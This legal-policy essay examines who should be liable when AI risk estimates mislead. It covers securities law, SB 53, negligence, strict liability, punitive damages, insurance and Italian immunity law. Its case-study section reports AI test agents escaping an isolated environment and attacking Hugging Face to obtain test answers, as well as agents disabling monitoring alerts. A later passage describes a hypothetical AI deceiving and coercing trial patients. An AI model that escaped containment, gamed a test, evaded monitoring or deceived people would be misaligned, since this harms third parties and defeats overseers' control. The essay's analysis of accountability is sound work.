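A developer can owe far more under securities law than under SB 53. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the prospectus contained an untrue statement about something material, or was misleading because it left out a fact. They do not have to prove that the company intended to mislead them or, usually, that they read the prospectus. If a company sold $10 billion of shares, and they lost a fifth of their value when a danger it had concealed became public, the damages could approach $2 billion, or 2,000 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. The money would go to investors, not to anyone the company's models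 had injured.

A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size, so even a small chance of catastrophe can be material. If a company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would bankrupt it, its shareholders' expected loss is $5 billion.

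The SEC requires companies to describe their main risks but not to give probabilities. A company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. Suppose a developer writes that its AI agents "could break into other companies' systems" when it knows they already have. The sentence is true, since the agents could do it again, but most readers will conclude that they never have.

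The federal appeals court that covers California has allowed two prominent lawsuits against companies accused of not telling investors that a risk had already materialized. In 2021 it let shareholders sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had discovered a flaw that exposed users' private data but told investors that its risks had not materially changed. In 2023 it allowed a similar suit against Facebook, which had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data when the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica already had. Facebook argued that investors understand risk factors to be about the future, a view that some other courts have accepted. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's case but dismissed it in 2024 without settling the question. The shareholders had the better argument, because investors will judge a danger very differently if it has already happened once.

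No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so a company can accurately write, as Anthropic did in its prospectus, that advanced AI "could" cause one. But if a company knows of serious incidents that fell short of a catastrophe but might lead to one, it should say that they have happened.

A statement such as "we believe the risk is low" is an opinion. In its 2015 *Omnicare* decision, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not untrue just because it proves wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis, for example that its own safety team disagreed. This standard is close to SB 53's good-faith exception, and the honest 1% estimate above would probably meet both.

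Companies already listed on a stock market have additional protection for their predictions. Under a 1995 federal law, investors generally cannot sue over a forward-looking statement, such as a profit forecast, if the company labelled it as one and added meaningful warnings. They also lose if they cannot prove that the company knew the statement was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings from this safe harbour because investors know least about a company selling shares to the public for the first time. An AI developer making its initial public offering therefore cannot use the safe harbour to defend a prediction such as "we expect our safeguards to keep pace with our models".

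It can still argue, under an older judge-made rule, that specific warnings elsewhere in the prospectus kept the prediction from being misleading. Its lawyers therefore have good reason to list every danger they can think of and to predict as little as possible.

### Whether the bans encourage silence

Soon after Newsom signed SB 53, a reader argued in the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* that the law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives companies a reason to avoid the subject, since a developer cannot mislead anyone about a risk it never mentions. Someone replied that the good-faith exception makes honest companies fairly safe. The first reader answered that saying nothing is still safer, especially for a company whose view goes against prevailing opinion.

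Another commenter, tlevin, pointed out that SB 53 also requires companies to publish their frameworks and risk assessments, so they cannot avoid the subject completely. The objector accepted this but noted that the requirement does not apply to podcasts and blog posts, where companies can still say nothing.

The reply works well for a large developer's test results, which the developer has to summarize for every new model. It is weaker for long-term estimates. A developer must assess the model it is releasing, but SB 53 does not require it to publish what its scientists expect from the models of 2030, which worried Hubinger most. Smaller frontier developers can say even less, because their reports need only basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

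The size of the penalty also matters. If lawyers think a candid estimate has a 1 in 20 chance of leading to SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, the expected cost is $50,000, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue. If they think the same estimate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a $2 billion judgment for shareholders, the expected cost is $2 million. Securities law is therefore likely to discourage candour much more than SB 53 does, at least among companies that sell shares to the public.

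SB 53 did not stop everyone from discussing catastrophic risk publicly. In the law's first year, Anthropic published a long risk report, and Hubinger kept his job after his post. But nobody knows how many estimates other companies decided not to publish.

Companies that want to avoid trouble are more likely to be vague than silent, because calling a risk "low" satisfies the duty to publish and is very hard to prove false. The Assembly committee noted that system cards already vary widely in detail, which can make some models look safer than others when they are not. A developer that reports a 1% risk and explains its doubts may look more dangerous than a competitor that has tested less and reports only a "low" risk.

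## The lawsuits of 2026 and the use of warnings as evidence

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental AI agents in an environment that was meant to be isolated. The agents escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had been trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). METR, which investigated the attack in August, thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

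OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July, although SB 53 did not require the company to report it, as KQED explains in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. On 4 August a group of state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, and asked it to preserve all relevant documents. The coalition included 15 states, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California opened its own investigation and served a subpoena on 30 September.

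On 16 November California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit OpenAI Group over the Hugging Face attack. This appears to be the first such suit by a US state, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

### What California alleges

In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, when it had "ignored or missed signs" for weeks that agents had escaped. By OpenAI's own account, it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring described in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

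This is the strongest part of the case, because a court can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did, without estimating any probabilities. Much will depend on the exact wording. A company can truthfully say "we monitor our models" even if its monitoring has gaps, but a claim of "constant oversight" is hard to reconcile with learning of an attack from the victim.

Bonta's other main claim is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He cites OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, as evidence that the company knew of the danger. He also quotes current and former employees who warned of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano used the same phrases in September 2026.

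Such general warnings are weak evidence about this particular attack. Someone who warns that criminals will use AI to break into computers has not predicted that a developer's own test agents will do it. Bonta's allegations are more specific. He says OpenAI knew that its models sometimes take destructive and deceptive actions to complete a task, and that its testing environment had flaws the models could exploit. If he can prove that OpenAI knew both before July, he will have little need to rely on the decade of warnings.

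He also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from models while training and testing them. This can be legitimate, because a developer cannot measure a model's hacking ability if the model refuses to hack. But it makes isolation and monitoring more important, since little else then stops the model from attacking real systems.

### More than 80 losses of control

OpenAI told the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta alleges that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

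The gap looks bad, but its meaning depends on facts still in dispute. If OpenAI presented the 27 as a complete list, the list was misleading. If it presented them as examples, or if most of the others were trivial, the omission is easier to defend. The number of tests matters too, because 80 failures in 1,000 tests would suggest much worse control than 80 in a million. Foreseeability depends mostly on when OpenAI learned of each incident, because it could have foreseen what happened in July from an incident it knew about in May, but not from one it discovered in September.

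Bonta accuses OpenAI of withholding the details that would settle such questions. He says it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. He alleges that the full extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

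### Why California used older laws

The title page of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) summarizes the complaint on the forum LessWrong and describes claims under the same two laws. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent" business practices, and legislators deliberately made it broad enough to cover new kinds of deception, according to the *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI*. Because the law covers unlawful practices, the state could in principle use it to argue that OpenAI also broke SB 53.

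The older Unfair Competition Law is easier to use against OpenAI than SB 53 is. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers only claims about catastrophic risk, and the Hugging Face attack fell far below its threshold for a catastrophe. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a statement that is likely to deceive the public can also count as fraudulent even if the speaker believed it. A developer that satisfies SB 53's good-faith exception can therefore still lose under the older law.

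California is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. At that rate, 200 violations by each of the two defendants would bring $1 million in penalties, the maximum under SB 53 for a single violation. California courts have sometimes counted each misleading communication as a separate violation, so the total could be far higher.

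The nuisance claim is less certain. A public nuisance interferes with a right that a community or a large number of people share, such as clean air or the use of a road. An attack on one company's servers does not obviously qualify. Bonta responds that OpenAI's agents also attacked other targets, including informational websites and foreign government databases of health information, and that anything connected to the internet could be attacked next.

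If the court accepts the nuisance theory, OpenAI's warnings will matter more. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld much of a nuisance judgment against three companies over lead paint. The court required proof that the companies had known of the danger when they promoted the paint for use in homes. A company's own warnings are an easy way to prove such knowledge.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He told Boone that since the attack OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. In a report of 26 August, OpenAI had also promised more isolated testing environments and tighter limits on internet access.

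He is right that other developers have the problem, since Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into real systems during tests. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, adds that METR and similar groups have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. But a shared failing is a poor defence, because a federal appeals court held in a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios that a whole industry can be careless. And if every major lab had identified the problem before July, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

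The reply also does not address the claim that OpenAI misled the public. If nobody in the industry can reliably contain these agents, a company's assurance that it has them under control is no less misleading.

### Suing over a catastrophe that has not happened

On 12 November a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to stop them from developing AI further, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The groups warn of "catastrophic" risks, so the main harm they fear has not happened yet.

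American courts can stop a dangerous activity before anyone is hurt, but a private plaintiff must first show a personal stake. In federal court, a future injury counts only if it is certainly impending or there is a substantial risk of it. The risk to each person can be very small. In 2006 a federal appeals court allowed the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, to challenge a rule on a chemical that damages the ozone layer. The rule gave each member a lifetime risk of skin cancer of about 1 in 200,000, but the group had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them would probably get skin cancer because of the rule.

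The risk of an AI catastrophe is different because a catastrophe would harm either nearly all of a group's members or none of them. If the chance of one is 10%, the expected number of victims is very large, but there is a 90% chance that no one in the group is harmed, so a judge cannot infer that any particular group probably has even one victim.

California's courts have their own rules, but these are also strict for private plaintiffs. Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property, and over a public nuisance only if it has injured them in some special way. Bonta does not have to meet either condition, which gives his suit a considerable advantage over one by private groups.

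Plaintiffs who want a federal court to halt development while their case continues must also show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. The judge therefore has to consider the probability of the disaster itself, which most civil cases don't require. Executives' warnings are the obvious evidence, but even Amodei's 25% is below what most people would call likely, and he gave no date. His figure also doesn't show which company's model would cause the harm. Suing five companies at once partly avoids that problem, but their competitors could continue development.

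AI companies can also argue that the decision does not belong to judges. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, the plaintiff in an earlier case reports that OpenAI called the regulation of AI a "political question" for Congress and the president. The plaintiff replied that neither had acted. OpenAI's argument is much stronger against a demand to freeze an industry than against California's suit. Courts routinely decide whether a company deceived the public, but they have little experience deciding how fast a technology should advance.

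### The suits over ChatGPT

The other state suits mostly concern harm that plaintiffs say ChatGPT has already done. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June, in what its attorney general called the first such suit by a state. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the attorney general accused them of ignoring "internal and external safety warnings" and putting children at great risk. His office alleges that Altman personally directed ChatGPT's safety policies. If so, warnings from Altman's staff would be important evidence of what he knew.

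Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states filed separately but used the same lawyers and many identical passages. The states allege that ChatGPT harms children, gives adults dangerous medical advice and has coached people to kill themselves or others. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. The suits were still pending when California filed its own.

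In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. Such an order does not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

### Whether candour is punished

A company's lawyer who read California's complaint might well advise the company to say less. Bonta uses OpenAI's public warnings to show that the company knew of the danger. He also cites its later disclosures in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a month after that, in published research, that more capable models are harder to supervise. The figure of more than 80 incidents also came from OpenAI. A competitor that had lost control as often but kept no count would have had no figure to give investigators.

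The opposing argument is that a warning helps a company that acts on it. Suppose a developer estimates a 5% yearly chance that its test agents will escape and do $200 million of damage, an expected loss of $10 million a year. A better testing environment would cost $2 million a year and prevent nearly all of that loss. If the developer pays for the environment and agents escape anyway, it can use the estimate to help show that it took the danger seriously. But a plaintiff could use the same estimate against a developer that refused to pay, to show that it turned down a precaution worth about five times its cost.

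Suppose a second developer also refuses to pay for the precaution but has never estimated the risk. The plaintiffs have to hire experts to argue for 5%, and the company's experts can argue for 0.5%. At that figure the expected loss is only $1 million, so the precaution looks too expensive. The second developer is in a better legal position than the one that disclosed its estimate and refused to pay, although both were equally careless. Disclosing an estimate therefore does create evidence against a company, but mainly if the company fails to act on it.

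Both arguments find some support in the facts California alleges:

| What OpenAI said or did | How a plaintiff can use it | How OpenAI can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Warned about AI cyberattacks for nearly a decade | It knew of the danger | It took the danger seriously, if its precautions matched |
| Assured the public about monitoring and isolation | The assurances were misleading | Only if they were accurate |
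| Told investigators of more than 80 losses of control | It had disclosed only 27 to the public | It counted its failures and admitted them to the state |
| Reported in October that agents could disable monitoring | The danger continues | It looked for faults and published what it found |
| Strengthened its safeguards after July | Generally not as proof of earlier carelessness | The danger is now smaller |

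The last row reflects a California rule of evidence. If a company takes a precaution after an accident, plaintiffs generally cannot use it to prove that the company was careless beforehand, partly because companies might otherwise be afraid to fix problems. The rule does not cover warnings made before the accident or, in general, reports on what went wrong.

OpenAI's warnings add fairly little to the complaint. Without them, Bonta could still cite the alleged signs of escape, the monitoring that OpenAI allegedly promised and did not carry out, and the call from Hugging Face. His claim that OpenAI deceived the public depends mostly on the company's assurances. Silence about the general danger would not have helped OpenAI much, since plaintiffs can quote other experts to show that the harm was foreseeable. Bonta also treats OpenAI's alleged silence about its own incidents as a reason to sue.

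The greater danger is that companies will stop looking for incidents and recording them. The attorneys general's letter of 4 August covers internal documents as well as public ones, so a private memo estimating the chance of an escape could also become evidence. A company can avoid creating that evidence by never asking its staff for an estimate, as Ramakrishnan feared. Whether courts discourage such avoidance will depend partly on how they treat the more than 80 incidents. Other developers will have a reason not to count incidents if the count becomes the main proof against OpenAI, but careful record-keeping will carry much less legal risk if the court concentrates on what OpenAI told the public and failed to fix.

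Prosecutors at L'Aquila accused the experts only of false reassurance, and the experts' refusal to rule out a strong earthquake helped to acquit them. California is using both OpenAI's reassurances and its warnings as evidence against it. The two are consistent, because a company can know that its agents are dangerous and still tell people that it has them under control. Warnings count differently in the two cases because seismologists cannot stop an earthquake, whereas OpenAI decided when to run its tests and how well to isolate them.

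## Proposals for who should answer when a risk estimate misleads

A risk estimate usually passes through several people before it reaches the public, and each can mislead in a different way. The company researcher who made the estimate can keep quiet when a manager rewrites the figure. An independent scientist who checks it can reason badly. The company can leave the figure out of its published summary, and an official can repeat the summary's claims on television without checking them.

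The L'Aquila convictions prompted governments to study the role of scientific advisers. In October 2012, the month of the verdict, a forum of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, proposed a project that would cover their legal liability (Sgard 2014, *Lessons Learned from Recent Crises*). The resulting report, *Scientific Advice for Policy Making*, appeared in April 2015. Piotrowski quotes its finding that advisory bodies "usually consider that their role ends when the advice is provided" and speak publicly only when someone misinterprets their advice. Even by that standard, the L'Aquila experts should have corrected De Bernardinis once they knew what he had said.

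The OECD has since advised governments to settle everyone's responsibilities and liabilities before a crisis. The legal scholar Marta Simoncini also wants the law to divide these roles much more clearly, according to *The L'Aquila Seven*. But a clear division can leave an official's public statements without an outside check. The L'Aquila appeal judges separated advising from informing the public, so only the official himself had a legal duty to check his words against the experts' opinion.

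### Negligence and the Hand formula

The American judge Learned Hand, who had also written the 1932 tugboat decision, offered a formula for reasonable care in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A defendant is careless if the precaution would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented on average:

B < P × L

- B is the cost, or burden, of the precaution.
- P is the probability of the harm without it.
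- L is the size of the loss.

A court uses the same arithmetic as the cost-loss rule for earthquakes, but applies it afterwards to someone else's decision. Suppose a barge owner saves $1,000 in wages by leaving a barge unattended, which creates a 5% chance of $100,000 in damage. The expected loss is $5,000, more than the $1,000 saved, so the owner was careless. A court can check the 5% against years of harbour accidents.

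Suppose a catastrophe kills a million people, and an AI developer could have prevented it by delaying a release at a cost of $50 million. If the court values each death at $10 million, the loss is $10 trillion.

| Probability of the catastrophe | Expected loss | Was it careless not to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $1 million | No |
| 1 in a million | $10 million | No |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | Yes |
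| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | Yes |

The answer depends on whether the true probability was above or below 1 in 200,000, and no evidence could show a jury which it was. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 study, two groups that had debated the subject at length still gave estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe that differed by a factor of more than 150.

In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, describes another difficulty. To prove negligence, the injured person has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and under current American law, declining to build the system doesn't count as one. A developer that takes every known precaution and still leaves a 1% chance of disaster may therefore not be negligent.

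The formula works better for a company's statements than for its products. Printing "our researchers put the risk at 1%" next to the word "safe" costs almost nothing, so leaving it out is careless even if the true risk is far below 1%. The company might lose sales, but a court should not count lost profits from misinformed customers as part of that cost.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, whoever causes harm pays for it, even if they took reasonable care. Weil's examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* are blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. American courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, meaning uncommon ones that stay highly risky even when everyone is careful. Weil thinks courts could treat training and releasing unpredictable, uncontrollable AI systems the same way, or that state legislatures could require them to.

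Strict liability would weaken one reason for companies to stay silent about risks. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect companies' lawyers to push for less candour, because honest warnings can become evidence that a harm was foreseeable. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness, so they would have much less need for such evidence.

A judge would still have to find that advanced AI is abnormally dangerous, which raises the same dispute over probability. But the judge would only need to find the risk "highly significant", not choose between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. A more serious limitation is that strict liability gives developers a reason to be careful but not to be honest, because a company would owe the same amount whether it had called its model "safe" or published the 1%.

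Legal scholars also disagree about how much to expect from lawsuits. Van der Merwe and colleagues see lawsuits mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation is in place. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers create risks for other people. He is right about the problem, but liability fully addresses it only when the developer can pay.

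An AI system that killed a million people would bankrupt its developer, as Noema points out. That prospect would deter developers, but not enough, although one commenter on Weil's summary thought it would be sufficient. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. Society's expected loss is $10 billion, but the shareholders' is only $500 million, so the company has a financial reason to spend at most a twentieth of what removing the risk would be worth to society.

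### Weil's punitive damages

Weil proposes using punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation, to make companies pay for the larger risk that a smaller accident reveals. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* describes a hypothetical AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. They can be compensated, but the accident also shows that the developer released a system whose aims it had misjudged, and a more capable system with the same fault might have done far worse.

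The punitive damages for each plaintiff would be:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- S is the sum that this plaintiff receives in punitive damages.
- N is the expected harm too large for anyone to compensate, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or released the system.
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the system.
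- EP measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury also reduce the larger risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the larger risk, EP is 1. If they reduce it by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of that measure over all the compensable harms.

Weil considers a 1 in a million chance of human extinction. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, extinction would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and N, the expected loss, is $80 billion. Suppose the patients suffered $100 million of harm in total, and one of them is owed $1 million in compensation. If her injury has an average connection to the larger risk, she would also receive 1% of N, or $800 million, in punitive damages.

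The last two terms are meant to stop developers from preventing only the small, embarrassing accidents. A company that trained its system to avoid lawsuits without making it less dangerous would pay less compensation, but it would still owe the punitive damages if any victims remained.

Weil defines CT as the harm expected beforehand but suggests measuring it by the harm the system has actually done. Under that measure, the awards add up to N, but the developer pays only if there is a small accident. If the chance of one was 1 in 10, the developer would pay an average of $8 billion for an $80 billion risk. Using the expected harm corrects this, but the developer would then owe $800 billion after the accident, which few companies could pay.

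N is as hard to verify as the probability in Hand's formula. Weil proposes that testers estimate, for each route to catastrophe, whether a system could follow it and, if so, how likely it would be to do so. Adding up these probabilities gives a minimum, because testers will miss some routes. He accepts that there may be no single correct figure and would let juries choose one from the range that a reasonable person could have reached. For extinction, that range might run from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000, which in this example would put total damages between $800 million and $8 trillion.

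Existing law is also a serious obstacle. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The patient in this example would receive punitive damages of 800 times her compensation. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to adopt his scheme, but they cannot override a constitutional limit.

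Weil concedes that the scheme works poorly if the most dangerous systems give no warning through smaller accidents. He also argues, in work published by the Institute for Law & AI, that one lab can push the leading labs to move faster and take less care, and that courts cannot sensibly make that lab pay for the harm this race later causes.

The proposal has one clear advantage over ordinary negligence in dealing with misleading estimates. Because N depends on what the developer knew or should have known, it could not reduce what it owes by never asking its staff for an estimate.

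### Insurance and the nuclear model

Weil would also make developers buy liability insurance before training or releasing a powerful model. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which he proposed insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could go ahead only if it persuaded an insurer to sell it an affordable policy. The insurer would have its own money at stake and less reason than the developer to be optimistic, and it could refuse coverage before any accident happened.

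However, insurers can cover only limited losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses about $20 billion as a loss that they could feasibly cover, fully or in large part. That would compensate the families of 2,000 people at $10 million per death, but it is only 0.2% of the losses from a $10 trillion catastrophe.

The nuclear industry faced the same difficulty in the 1950s. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the United States limited what the industry would owe for a nuclear accident to the maximum insurance available to it, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar system for what it calls "Critical AI Occurrences". The developer's liability would be:

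- strict, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness;
- exclusive, so that they could claim only from the developer;
- limited by a cap well above what the developer could be expected to pay by itself, with compulsory insurance.

The cap and the exclusivity are meant to make the risk insurable, since an insurer can price a policy more easily if it knows the most it could owe and faces fewer lawsuits. The government can pay for some of the harm that exceeds private insurance coverage, as it does for nuclear accidents.

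AI differs from nuclear power in ways that matter to insurers. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". *Catastrophic Liability* acknowledges the objection that nuclear weapons involve central control and distinct catastrophic events, and replies that civilian power stations are the better comparison. That answers only part of the objection, because a power station stays in one place under one operator, while thousands of strangers can use an AI model and, if the developer has published it, modify it.

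Exclusive liability would also prevent anyone from suing the researcher or the outside scientist over a misleading estimate, so both could speak more freely. But it would equally protect an official who had carelessly told the public that a model was safe.

None of these schemes can collect money after human extinction, because no victims, companies or courts would be left. The threat of paying damages can influence a developer only if it concerns events that courts would survive. For the worst outcomes, only the parts that take effect beforehand are useful, such as an insurer's refusal to provide cover or damages for a smaller accident.

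### Immunity and Italy's 2026 law

Other proposals try to protect people who estimate risks honestly. After the L'Aquila scientists' acquittal, EPS News' *The L'Aquila sentences* (2015) reported that fear of liability had made some scientists too cautious, which led to false or exaggerated alarms. Like Italy, Chile prosecuted over a disaster, charging three officials with manslaughter for failing to sound a tsunami alarm in 2010. Louisiana instead passed immunity laws after a controversy over a doctor's decisions in a New Orleans hospital during Hurricane Katrina.

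Immunity for anyone who acts in good faith would be too broad, since it could have covered De Bernardinis, who may have believed his own reassurance. SB 53's exception is better because it also requires the statement to be reasonable.

Italy has now adopted a partial immunity from prosecution. In April 2025 an assembly of mayors in Friuli, in the north-east, resolved to immediately suspend the work of their municipal civil protection groups, except for training and school visits, and demanded protection from prosecution. In January 2026 the government quoted their resolution when it introduced a bill, *Disposizioni in materia di protezione civile* (Senato della Repubblica, 2026). The bill's first version gave immunity only for manslaughter and injury, and only when the mistake came from lack of skill.

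Ministers proposed much broader protection in June. According to Radiocor's *Ddl protezione civile*, the civil protection minister, Nello Musumeci, wanted to restore people's peace of mind without excusing anyone from acting carefully. The text that the Senate passed on 4 August, Camera dei deputati's *Disposizioni in materia di protezione civile* (2026), has these main rules:

- Officials, staff and volunteers escape punishment for any crime of negligence in civil protection work if they followed official guidelines that suited the case. Where there are no guidelines, good practice counts instead.
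- Otherwise, volunteers answer only for gross negligence. Officials and staff have this protection only for urgent measures in an emergency.
- Judges must consider the scientific uncertainty, how foreseeable the event was, the urgency, the available data and each person's own role.

Parliament's research paper *Disposizioni in materia di protezione civile* (Senato della Repubblica e Camera dei deputati, 2026) compares the first rule with a 2017 law on doctors. The new law goes further, because the doctors' law excuses only a lack of skill and leaves other carelessness punishable.

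Parliament gave final approval on 21 October 2026. President Sergio Mattarella signed the law but warned the government and both chambers that other professions might now ask for the same treatment, according to Sky TG24's *Legge su protezione civile, Mattarella firma ma muove rilievi* (2026). He asked them to consider a consistent set of rules instead of separate exemptions. Another problem is that the government writes the guidelines and so helps decide when its own officials escape punishment. Judges keep some control because they can find that a guideline did not suit the case.

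The law can apply to risk assessments as well as rescues, because the civil protection code, which Cesvot reproduces, counts forecasting as civil protection work. The law would probably not have protected De Bernardinis. No sensible guideline would have recommended announcing that there was no danger before the experts met, and a television interview a week before the earthquake was hardly an urgent emergency measure. The third rule would have helped the six scientists more, since it requires judges to consider each person's role. But the list of protected people does not mention the Major Risks Commission, so a university professor who advises it might have to argue that the law applies. The new rules also cover only criminal cases, and families can still sue for damages.

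### Judging the records instead of the outcome

To judge an estimate fairly, a court has to know what the speaker knew at the time. Weil makes the same point about N, arguing that testers may use an accident to decide which dangers to examine but should not raise the earlier probability because of it.

Registering risk estimates would make it easier to decide who should answer for a misleading one. Before releasing a model, a developer would deposit its risk estimate and reasoning with an outside body, as seismologists do with forecasts in prospective tests. The deposited copy would show whether managers had changed the analysts' figure before publishing it.

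The outside body could also score registered estimates of smaller events. Suppose a developer gives each of 50 unrelated safeguards a 10% chance of failing within a year. If those estimates are right, about five should fail, so if 15 do, the developer has been badly overconfident. But a good score on safeguards would not prove skill at judging catastrophes. Developers would also fear that plaintiffs would use the registered estimates against them. A legislature could reduce that fear by barring plaintiffs from using a registered estimate to show that a harm was foreseeable if the developer had taken reasonable precautions against the risk.

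Independent assessors could catch a misleading summary before anyone is hurt, provided they are allowed to publish their findings without the developer's approval. METR's review of Claude Opus 5.5 did not meet this condition, because Anthropic could edit METR's summary. Assessors also depend on the developer for access, and a developer may not invite back an assessor whose findings embarrass it. A regulator could solve this by choosing the assessors and requiring developers to give them access.

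### A 1% risk that a summary calls "safe"

Suppose a researcher at an AI lab estimates a 1% chance that, within a year, criminals will use the lab's new model to shut down hospital computers and kill several hundred patients. An independent scientist checks the estimate and agrees. In its public summary, the lab says only that the model is "safe". A health official who has seen only the summary repeats this on television and tells hospitals that they need no extra backup systems. Eight months later, criminals use the model in such an attack, and 400 patients die.

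At $10 million per death, the loss is $4 billion. Suppose the company had also rejected a $5 million filter that would have cut the risk by 40%. The filter would have prevented an average of $16 million in harm, so the company was careless under Hand's formula. If the true risk was 0.1%, the filter would have prevented an average of only $1.6 million in harm, and the company was not careless. Its lawyers would therefore dispute the 1% estimate, but they would have difficulty disowning it because it came from the company's own researcher.

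The families could still lose, because a civil court normally requires a probability above 50%, and the chance that the filter would have stopped this attack is about 40%. In some medical cases, American courts award a share of the damages equal to the chance of recovery that the patient lost. That approach would give the families $1.6 billion.

| Scheme | Scientist and researcher | Company | Official |
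|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Not liable for a sound estimate | Careless, but the link to the deaths is hard to prove | Perhaps careless for not asking for the evidence |
| Strict liability | Not liable | Owes the full $4 billion | Not liable |
| Weil's punitive damages | Not liable | Owes more, for worse attacks that the model might have enabled | Not liable |
| Nuclear model | Nobody can sue them | Company or its insurer pays, up to the cap | Nobody can sue |
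| Immunity for reasonable statements in good faith | Protected | Not protected, because it knew of the 1% | Depends on whether it was reasonable to trust the summary |
| Registered estimates | The record supports them | The record shows that it knew | The record shows what was available to check |

An Italian-style law would protect the official from prosecution only if a suitable guideline allowed officials to rely on a company's summary. In the United States, the families would probably get nothing from the federal government for the official's words, because federal law generally excludes damages claims over misrepresentation.

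The company should answer for the word "safe", since it knew of the 1% estimate and chose what to publish. The official deserves some blame for basing safety advice on a sales document. Penalizing the researcher for failing to correct the summary would be a mistake, because researchers who fear penalties would write vaguer estimates. Giving researchers a protected right to report misleading summaries to the regulator would be more useful.

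### Proving reliance when the public had no choice

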